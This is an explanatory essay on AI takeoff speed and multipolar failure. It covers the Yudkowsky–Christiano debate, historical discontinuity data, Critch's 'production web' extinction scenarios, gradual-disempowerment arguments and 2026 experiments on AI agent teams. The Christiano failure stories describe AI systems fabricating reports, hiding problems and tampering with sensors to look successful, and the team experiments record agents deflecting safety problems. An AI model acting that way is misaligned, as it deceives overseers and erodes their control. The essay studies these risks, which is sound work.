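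The argument also needs a way to measure the speed of progress, which Yudkowsky did not think existed. Christiano proposed either fixing a task and recording how much computing it takes as methods improve, or fixing the resources and recording how good the results are. He cited OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard had been taking a little over a year to halve. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a cool thing to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important. A measure of image recognition does not show how fast AI is approaching the ability to do research, and Christiano granted that the difficulty might be in combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

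### The model in which runaway time halves

Christiano's other model, in which the time an AI needs to run away by itself halves every year, leaves human researchers out. If the first system needs two years, its successors look like this:

| Year in which the system appears | Time it needs to run away | When it would finish if started at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1 year | Year 2 |
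| 2 | 6 months | Year 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 months | Year 3.25 |
| 13 | About 2 hours | Year 13 |

The two-hour system arrives eleven years after a slower one could have finished.

Christiano did not spell this out in the chat, but the model also implies that if people start every system as soon as it exists, the run that finishes first lasts 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the halving period. If the time halves every year, that run lasts about 17 months. For it to last only two hours, the time would have to halve every 83 minutes. So anyone who expects a two-hour takeoff has to deny that the curve is smooth.

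Yudkowsky denied it, since he expected the time to drop from infinity straight to a small number. He said early AIs are less useful than a human civilization because they are less complete and less self-contained. Christiano replied that even for a self-contained society of AIs, one would still have to explain why it made almost no progress and then suddenly made very rapid progress. To Yudkowsky, this sounded like asking what impact on global warming he would have predicted at the stage of *Homo erectus*, an early human species. Christiano said he did not understand the comparison. He saw no core of generality that GPT-3 lacked, and expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level.

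Christiano conceded that nobody would start the slow systems. Building one would be a large engineering project, and people would improve AI faster by continuing to do the work themselves. An AI working alone becomes worth starting only at the crossover, when it can improve AI faster than they can. This makes his forecast harder to check in advance, because until then nobody will have built the two-year system, and Yudkowsky can go on doubting that it is possible.

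### Innovation against industry

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a measure of performance across a large industry. Christiano accepted this description. In his experience of technology, innovations usually have small effects at first and turn into industries as people improve them. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind nearly all modern AI, already looked to him like a stereotypical industry, growing fast and becoming more predictable as it grew.

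This is why he expected large jumps mainly in uncrowded fields. One LessWrong commenter thought the printing press was such a case, since producing manuscripts took the equivalent of only about 25,000 full-time workers when the press appeared. Christiano agreed that a single AI project may go from useless to working as soon as its programmers learn a standard trick. Programmers on the world's best projects already know the trick, so those projects rarely improve this way.

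He also said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost. A result worth far less would not surprise him, nor would one worth ten times its cost in a case picked because it worked well.

Applied to AGI, this becomes two predictions. The first is that investment makes progress smoother, and the second is that people will be spending heavily on every relevant technology before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's doubts about investors concern the second. Even if progress in a field fully confirmed the first, the crucial work could be happening in an area that nobody was funding.

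Nuclear weapons were the hardest case for Christiano, and he called them the outer limit of what looked plausible. But he thought the atomic bomb had more in common with an industry than Yudkowsky allowed. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and it took a few more years and a few more tens of billions to significantly improve destruction per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the United States, which by his figures accounted for about 35 percent of world munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that someone determined to find a smooth graph could always find one, for example by plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of plotting destruction per bomb.

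A LessWrong reader raised the deeper objection that the causation might run the other way. A field that offers many small improvements can employ many people, because ordinary researchers can make progress and investors see returns, while a field that depends on a few large discoveries will attract only a few people. If so, the large number of people in AI is evidence that current methods give steady gains, but it does nothing to smooth out a large discovery that those methods miss. Christiano answered that such discoveries should show up in the record of other technologies. For algorithms, he guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, and steady improvement for the other 90 percent.

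### AlphaGo as a test case

Both men thought AlphaGo supported their views. Yudkowsky kept saying that it had surprised people with Christiano's views, so Christiano tried to work out how much earlier than expected it had arrived.

He began by measuring Go skill in stones, the head start given to a weaker player. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best of them played like strong amateurs. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui four years later was four or five stones better than those programs. That was close to the trend, and about one of those stones came from faster hardware during play. The best humans were only a stone or two better than that version, so Christiano thought beating them was not a big discontinuity.

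AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing itself, made the larger jump, gaining about eight more stones. The participants often called it AlphaZero. Christiano estimated that it was seven to ten stones above the trend, with computing explaining about three of them. He guessed that it was six years ahead of schedule, and said he would still grant it a lead of about five years over the nearest competition.

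Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit because somebody looking back could try one measure after another until the past looked predictable. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating calculated from who beats whom. Christiano explained that he had been using "stones" to mean a fixed Elo difference, and redid the calculation in Elo points. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about 5, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and something more because self-play exaggerates differences at the top, which left seven to nine years. He added that his overall best guess was probably ten years, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

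So Christiano's estimate doubled in an afternoon, moving towards Yudkowsky's view, but he kept his explanation of the jump. Very few people had been trying to build better Go programs, and Zen, one of the strongest before AlphaGo, was mostly the work of a single programmer. AlphaGo came from a large laboratory entering a field of hobbyists and small teams, and even then the jump took a few years. He saw a long slog in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where far more people worked.

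Yudkowsky objected that all of this was easy to say afterwards. He remembered nobody in AI predicting a year ahead that programs would soon beat professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them. Christiano pointed out that the trend he was using came from a 2014 graph. This rebuts the charge that he chose his measure with hindsight, but extending the trend would still have missed AlphaGo Zero by a decade. The Go case best supports Christiano's claim about neglected fields. We can't tell from it whether the work that leads to AGI will resemble Go or translation.

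### A survey of historical jumps

The participants also had systematic evidence on how often technologies improve abruptly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a measure that has been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years of progress, so the new technology arrives 95 years early. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

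AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 separate events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. On average, large robust jumps made up 14 percent of the progress in a trend, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale, not far from Christiano's guess of 10 percent for algorithms. But AI Impacts sought out trends that seemed likely to jump, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

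Many of the ten events don't seem to count against Christiano's view. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot a shell 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. In each case the record jumped, but the value to users rose much less, if at all. Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are paying to improve, and few people were paying for height or bulk.

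Other events fit Yudkowsky's picture better. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists a threshold among the possible reasons, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Thresholds also explain the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains all entered the Atlantic record at once, when an aeroplane could finally fly far enough to cross. An ability that AI needs before it can do research unaided could work in the same way. Yet someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the Atlantic jump, and Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles.

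Within AI, the researchers found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's win over the world champion. They also found no such jump from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, but they had only two previous years of contest results, too few to establish much of a trend. If Christiano's final estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, its lead was about ten years, although that lead built up over several versions and the survey measures single steps.

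Nuño Sempere's separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* found what he judged to be big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent. He argued that people have worked on AI for sixty years, so the easy discoveries may be gone. He also argued that Yudkowsky's forecast requires a jump near human level, whereas the counts include a jump anywhere in a technology's history.

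### Shulman's coincidence and Bensinger's objection

Carl Shulman, answering a question from Bensinger, gave another reason to doubt a sudden leap. He accepted that AI progress would accelerate wildly as AI improved its own hardware and software, but he thought this feedback loop could explain the acceleration without a sudden algorithmic leap. He argued that the history of technology, including computer science, suggests that when thousands or millions of people contribute, their discoveries mostly average out into steady progress. A secret algorithm that produced a massive leap, with no inferior predecessors, would therefore be a "separate, additional miracle", and it would have to happen just as the feedback loop was getting going.

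The AI Impacts survey suggests that such a coincidence would be rare. It found about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 percent chance of one in a given trend per decade. This estimate is very rough because some of the trends include thousands of years of slow change and poor records. Shulman granted that AI is somewhat more likely to pass a milestone during a period of unusually easy progress, as when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics chips, but he thought most milestones would still come outside such periods.

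Shulman's argument is strongest if the leap and the feedback loop have separate causes. Yudkowsky thinks they arrive together because the discovery that makes AI general also starts the loop, just as the last layer of a nuclear pile starts the chain reaction. Shulman can still say that leaps that large are rare at any time. He also had evidence from AI itself. Systems far smaller than a human brain were already mastering a good deal of mathematics and language, and AI had taken decades to cross the range of human skill in many fields where people kept working on it.

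Bensinger's doubts about aeroplanes and ships extended to all the historical evidence. He imagined two universes, one containing an algorithm, unlike current ones, that can do science as well as a person on modest hardware, and one without it. He saw no reason why the history of ships, bridges or explosives should differ between the two. If it did not, that history is no evidence of which universe we live in. A LessWrong reader made a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists had good reason to fear that it might create a black hole, it would be absurd to reassure them that it cost too small a share of world output to destroy the world.

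Bensinger suggested a way the evidence might still be relevant. Perhaps some worlds are more tractable than others, so that clever ideas pay off hugely in every field, and the dull history of bridges suggests that ours isn't one of them. Ngo endorsed a weak version of this and added that the examples might also share something about how competitive innovation is. Christiano's use of the record, as Cotra described it, was closer to Ngo's addition, since how often a small group outdoes a large effort depends partly on how people search for ideas, not just on what there is to find. Christiano also told the LessWrong reader that he was predicting smooth growth in what AI can do, not claiming that AI is safe or even that its dangers would emerge gradually.

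The history of bridges is therefore weak evidence, and a good argument about how intelligence works would outweigh it. Shah thought physicists had such an argument about nuclear weapons before the first test, because the bomb relied on entirely new physics. Yudkowsky's nearest equivalent is his belief that general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks do. Shah was not convinced, and without that belief he saw no detail of AI that should move him far from the historical record.

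## The case for studying many AI systems and institutions together

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about takeoff, but both worked mainly on single-system alignment. Andrew Critch thought this focus left out a large part of the danger. In March 2021, about five months before the logged conversations began, he posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Some of the stories play out over years and others over months. Critch asked readers not to dwell on the difference, because he thought the same kind of process could be fatal at either speed.

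### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls such a process a "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP. It is robust if it keeps going when somebody interferes with one of its participants, and agent-agnostic if it reaches much the same outcome regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but who is in front may change. Talking the whole group out of going may even be easier than keeping one member out of the restaurant.

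Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who posts as tkgilbert and helped Critch with the concept, explained it through the roles people play in a market. He thought that to understand why a market fails, asking whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators can be more useful than asking what a particular firm will do.

Critch suspects that a robust process usually contains a control loop, meaning feedback that pushes it back on course. Competition between companies can provide this feedback. If one company gives up a profitable but dangerous practice, its rivals take its customers and the practice continues. He sees the erosion of safety standards in a race between AI companies as one such process. Other robust processes protect people, such as the routines that let some organizations run hazardous operations with very few accidents.

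If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one AI system may achieve little, because another will take over its role. Somebody would have to change the rules under which the systems interact, a problem economists call mechanism design.

### The production web

In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms turn it into software that helps managers run a company. Managers find it can do nearly all of their work, including settling conflicts among staff. Companies that rely on it make decisions and close deals faster, so the rest must adopt it or fall behind.

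In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies start to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers until the group can operate without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payouts.

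For a while people do very well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. But banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would have used to see what was going on. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawyers struggle to build a case because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices.

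Eventually everyone realizes that the companies are pursuing something incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

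Critch then changes the details and keeps the ending:

| Version | What people automate first | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon the banks, and governments lose track of them |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate and regulators demand more reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give way or lose influence |
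| 1d | Bargaining between businesses | The change takes months, and most people think humanity has won the lottery |

Critch does the same with a war between two countries that deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. One country's detection system malfunctions and, depending on the version, either launches the weapons itself or gives false information to human officers who have orders to launch them. Better detectors would make this accident less likely, but he thinks the practice of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause.

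The variations clarify the concept, but they are not independent evidence for it, because Critch chose each ending. Readers still need a reason to think that competition would overcome the many people in these stories who want to stop.

### How obedient systems could fail their owners

The story leaves it unclear whether the companies' AIs do what their owners want. Critch describes their real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. When readers pressed him on this in the comments, he described a failure that could begin with fairly obedient systems.

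An AI chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it when its decisions drift from what the members want. These meetings take time, and when the board sees faster rivals gaining ground, it tells the AI to go ahead without meeting. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing the same, but they fail to reach an agreement.

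A simple game with invented payoffs shows the structure. Two companies each choose whether to keep the meetings, and each pair of numbers gives the benefit to the first company's owners and then to the second's:

| | Second company keeps meetings | Second company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps meetings | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| First company drops them | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

The first company does better by dropping the meetings whatever the second does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the second company keeps them, and 6 instead of 4 if the second drops them. The second company faces the same choice, so two AIs that give their owners honest, accurate advice about it will leave both sets of owners with 6 when they could have had 10. The bargaining between the companies has failed, even though neither AI has disobeyed anyone.

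Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If a company kept 99.99 percent of its concern for human interests at each compromise, and nobody repaired the losses, it would have about 37 percent left after 10,000 compromises and practically nothing after a million. Critch acknowledges that sufficiently well-aligned systems might correct themselves, but he doubts that this would hold across very different bargaining situations.

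He expects companies to deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give their own stakeholders an advantage, a much lower standard than being safe for a world economy that runs on it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and invest heavily, and that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also thought AI could cause or worsen existential risks other than misalignment. But he thought that AI systems that really tried to do what their users wanted would prevent the production web.

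His main question was what any particular AI in the story does at the point where its company stops helping people. An aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then deliver the proceeds to its shareholders, who want to stay alive. He argued that competition can explain why everyone invests but not what happens to the returns. If oxygen and food were running short, aligned machines should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

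He also asked why the automated chief executive would not explain to its board where things were heading and ask for help, since the outcome would be a disaster for the AI's own objectives as well as for the owners. Another commenter added that many such AIs, reasoning independently, could each propose a plan to slow down and then negotiate it with the others. In the game above, they would look for a contract that made both companies keep their meetings. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued similarly that people who had solved single-system alignment could use the systems they already had to design cooperative AI.

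Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to act too quickly for such conversations to happen. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners satisfied day to day while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He thought that if the AI can serve them only under constant supervision, researchers have not yet solved the problem.

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Critch calls the AI fairly well aligned because it follows the order to speed up, and Christiano calls it misaligned because it can foresee that the result will ruin the people who gave the order. They also disagree about facts, and one commenter suggested that this disagreement is about how much work the meetings take. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, a company that skips the check has a competition problem and an AI with a small fault. If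 checking takes a large share of the effort of training the AI, the fault in the AI is much more serious. Neither Critch nor Christiano estimated how much work checking would take.

Christiano calculated how much owners would lose by caring for people. In his example, companies reinvest 99 percent of their income on average, while one owner reinvests only 95 percent and spends the rest on human welfare. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that owner's share will have fallen by about half. The owner would still be some 5,000 times richer than at the start. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third, which makes his point a little stronger. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

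Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about an early advantage for people who cared only about power. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within one of them comes to put efficient business first, too gradually to alarm anyone. This subculture makes its host culture more productive, so the other culture copies it to keep up. In time, the two subcultures cooperate with each other better than their host cultures do. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He said an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should eliminate that kind of sharing. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, because they could negotiate faster and more creatively. Such a deal is possible, but it does not explain why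 the firms' owners could not make deals of their own.

Carl Shulman, who later took part in the MIRI logs, argued that governments would intervene. A few powerful states control much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries, and they already regulate companies over dangers far smaller than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn that they too were about to die. These states would be few enough to bargain with each other, and they could slow down without falling behind smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

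Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans went extinct, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman thought the United States and China could knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advisers, but probably would not. He also thought that aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove most of the danger.

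Another commenter drew a better example for Critch's side from the war story. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs that sincerely try to help them but are worse at strategy than everyone believes. The AIs recommend automatic retaliation, and a conflict begins and moves too quickly for people to step in. Shulman thought that an AI trusted with so much should be able to forecast such a disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume that it also does so in strategy. This failure can happen even if the AIs are loyal, but it requires a particular gap in their competence, and it is less clear that such a gap would last for years in an economy.

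### A gradual failure with a different cause

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had described a failure of society as a whole, in two parts. He wrote that the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI system suddenly overwhelming its creators was probably wrong.

In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it has prevented. If AI lowers the number of reported crimes by any means that work, including discouraging reports, the statistics improve while people become less safe. Many cases like this across society could add up to a slow catastrophe, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

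The second part concerns patterns of behavior aimed at expanding their own influence. Training may produce them without anyone intending it, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. They can gradually come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown ("going out with a bang").

These stories look a lot like the production web. Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish another story, which he had written a few months before. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from April 2021, he imagined alignment being somewhat harder than he expected and society handling AI somewhat better. AI systems run factories, investments and defenses, and people train them to produce results that will look good in hindsight. A factory fabricates its earnings reports. After people catch such frauds, they train systems to avoid disapproval over longer periods, and the systems learn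 to hide problems for longer. Eventually machines tamper with the cameras and other sensors people rely on, so that everything appears fine.

Critch asked whether the individual machines were at fault in this story or the whole ecosystem. Christiano said that each machine was misaligned, because each searched for actions that would look good to people later, and together they succeeded. None of them was trying to help people but failing because of the others. He therefore thought it made sense to change what the individual systems were trying to do, even though thousands of them were involved.

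Christiano agreed with Critch that there might be a point of no return. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people had delegated their work. By then, he said, people have no other way of getting things done, and the employees together are powerful enough to stop people from taking the work back. The timing of any warning therefore matters. In the production web, the board members are already worried while the companies still appear to be benefiting everyone. Christiano's reply to Critch works only if owners get honest advice and act on it while they still have some choice.

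### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this line of thought beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, for example, so it has some reason to keep them fairly content even where elections are weak.

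As AI replaces people in these roles, the second kind of influence fades and the first gets weaker. A state that can tax automated companies and police its territory with machines has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Losing influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on lobbying, politicians can change the rules in their favor, and AI-made media can persuade people to accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI attempting a coup.

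This explains more clearly than the production web why institutions might drift away from human interests. Critch's story depends mainly on competition between firms, while Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions would stop needing ordinary people, and that this need has long protected them.

The main objection to the paper is close to Christiano's. One critic on LessWrong doubted that people with well-aligned AI would fail to ask for its advice or would ignore it. The critic expected people to remain formally in charge of organizations and to have AI representatives defending their interests. Shareholders gain nothing from a company that leaves them dead or powerless, so a company that serves them should avoid this outcome. The argument is strongest for people who own shares or hold office. Someone who has lost a job and owns nothing may get excellent AI advice and still have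 nothing to bargain with. But that would concentrate power among other humans, which differs from humanity as a whole losing control.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues took a broader and less apocalyptic approach in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They sort failures by the AI systems' goals. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals still get in one another's way. In conflict, systems with different goals harm each other. In collusion, systems cooperate when people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, selection pressures and the inability to make believable commitments. The production web, in these terms, involves conflict between firms under selection pressure, followed by a kind of collusion against their owners. Researchers can study each of these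 parts separately, without first deciding whether the whole story is plausible.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

By late 2026, researchers were directly testing whether groups of AI agents behave differently from single ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents worked in groups of nine, with up to eight jobs per group. Each agent chose which resource to request, and all of them saw the same record of earlier results.

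The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, agents saw no extra number in their instructions. In the second, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the third, each saw a different one. The second and third conditions used exactly the same set of prompts, 24 numbers shown to nine agents each, and differed only in how the researchers assigned the prompts to groups. The table gives the average number of jobs completed:

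| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol's agents requested the resource labeled A 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they did not. But the number of Sol groups that completed all eight jobs rose from zero with a shared number to nine without one. For Gemini, it rose from one to 13. Another model, Haiku, chose A in every condition, so the numbers did not spread out its requests.

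This clearly shows that a group can do worse even when its members' choices, taken together, are almost unchanged. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed the difference. But the agents had no conflicting interests, and giving them different numbers removed most of the loss. The result supports testing AIs in groups, but it provides little evidence about whether competition would make them abandon their owners.

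Srinivasan and colleagues came closer to that concern in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, designed so that no one could fully achieve both. They compared how far the teams and the single agents sacrificed one goal for the other.

Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents did. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to somebody else, which a single agent can't do. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. They kept to their own assignments, so a danger to the whole project could go unhandled.

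Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinating agent write a safety specification for the whole system. Critch would expect such a change of structure to work. The result is also fairly encouraging for Christiano's side, since the same models behaved about as safely as a single agent once properly organized. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that an operator cannot predict how a team will behave from results for a single agent, and that a team which does well on one task may do badly on another.

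*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) compares giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everyone, using four simulated settings with shared resources. The researchers have in mind situations such as colleagues sharing a computing budget or personal assistants arranging a group booking. Separate agents often did worse, but the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model, the setting and the measures the researchers tried. Some agents stopped taking part or left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached or influenced the agent concerned.

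A team leader or extra guidance could restore performance here too, but Paliskara and colleagues caution that a shared workspace may have neither. This matters even more for an economy, because an experimenter can appoint a coordinator with a line of instructions, while rival companies and governments have to agree on one, and failure to agree is what Critch fears. Nobody runs the world economy, so the comparison with a single coordinator also has no obvious equivalent there.

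The experiments can reveal mechanisms, such as agents all making the same choice at once or each leaving safety to the others, and let researchers test remedies cheaply. They can't measure how strong those mechanisms would be among millions of companies over several years. In the production web, careless firms grow, careful ones shrink or copy them, and owners gradually lose the ability to intervene. A fixed team of agents working on a short task doesn't face these pressures. To test Christiano's reply, researchers would need simulated firms that can grow or fail, with owners who decide how much oversight to pay for and AIs that advise them honestly about the consequences.

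## World output doubling times as a test of takeoff

In Christiano's forecast, and in most versions of Critch's production web, AI transforms the economy for years before people permanently lose control. Yudkowsky expects no such period, so growth statistics might show who is right. Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" proposes such a test. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. The same test applies to an eight-year doubling and a two-year one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky quoted the test and said he would happily argue that the four-year doubling will never happen.

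### The arithmetic

Output grows by about 19 percent a year if it doubles in four years, and by 100 percent if it doubles in one. At the usual 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even the slower of Christiano's two doublings requires growth about six times as fast.

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. If the intervals could overlap, nearly every takeoff would pass the test, because an economy that doubles in a year has normally also doubled over the four years ending at the same moment.

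Three invented paths show how the test works. Each leads up to the first year of 100 percent growth:

| Growth in the four years before | Output multiplies by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, 19%, 19%, 19% | 2.01 | Passes |
| 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 1.16 | Fails |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 1.94 | Narrowly fails |

The second path is close to what Yudkowsky expects. The third fails the test even though growth obviously speeds up every year. If the growth rate doubles each year until it reaches 100 percent (6.25, 12.5, 25, 50, 100), output grows by a factor of 2.24 in the four years before that, and the path passes. If the growth rate triples each year, output grows by a factor of only 1.56, and the path fails. The dividing line is a growth rate that multiplies by about 2.2 each year. The test therefore measures how steeply growth accelerates, and even a smooth acceleration can be too steep to pass.

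AI Impacts contrasts Christiano's definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow only if it lasts decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Christiano chose a threshold that, judging by history, would be hard to fail. The most likely past case of world output doubling without an earlier doubling that took four times as long dates from the spread of farming, between about 10,000 and 4,000 BC.

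### Smooth progress that fails the test

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point with two curves, one for the part of the economy that AI drives and one for everything else. AI's part can grow quickly and steadily for years while it is too small to noticeably affect the total. By the time it is large enough to do so, it is about to overtake the rest.

Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AIs and people are perfect substitutes, so that total output is just the sum of what each produces, and suppose AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 100 gives these figures:

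| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the first four years, and even slight growth in human output raises that factor above 2. So tripling each year is roughly the fastest growth in AI output that still passes the test. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people do, and total output has grown by a factor of only 1.5 over the previous four years.

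Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, but he expected several things to make its effect more gradual. People and AIs will probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI can raise output earlier. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the results. And investment cannot keep rising at its early pace once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

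Takeoff could also be steeper because most AIs might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. AI progress could then speed up noticeably once AIs do the work of millions of people, long before they do the work of billions. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue was in the tens of trillions of dollars. If it was only in the tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

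Christiano gave a 30 percent chance that the world would fail his test when he wrote "Takeoff Speeds". In the reply he raised this to 40 to 50 percent, but almost all of that probability was on paths close to the boundary, like the third one above. His probability for an abrupt jump had fallen below 10 percent. He had become more confident that takeoff would be continuous, although he was less confident that the test would detect this. A narrow failure would be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and only a path like the second would clearly support it.

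### Why Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend because it is the sum of more separate things than almost any other statistic, and because most products pass through many stages. If AI makes one of ten equally slow stages instantaneous, the product still takes 90 percent as long. He thought output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that only something outside the ordinary economy could move it off that trend permanently.

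He thought that getting permission was the slow stage for many products. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, but it took years before the vaccine could be sold. He said that aeroplanes and medical technology were expensive mainly because of regulation, and that it was illegal to build houses where people wanted them. Governments that wanted to double output could admit more immigrants and allow more construction, but they had chosen not to. He argued that if the law stops people from building houses, it will stop AIs too. Most barriers to trade and to hiring abroad have nothing to do with language, so even flawless machine translation would leave them in place.

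Yudkowsky also expected slow adoption to limit AI's effect on output before AGI. A sensible society, he said, could build new cities with fenced roads where self-driving cars that handle 99 percent of situations could run safely. He could imagine a world with freer construction and migration in which output doubled before AGI, though perhaps not in four years, but he didn't think ours was one. He expected the company that ended the world to also have the technology for a true self-driving car, still a few years away from regulatory approval.

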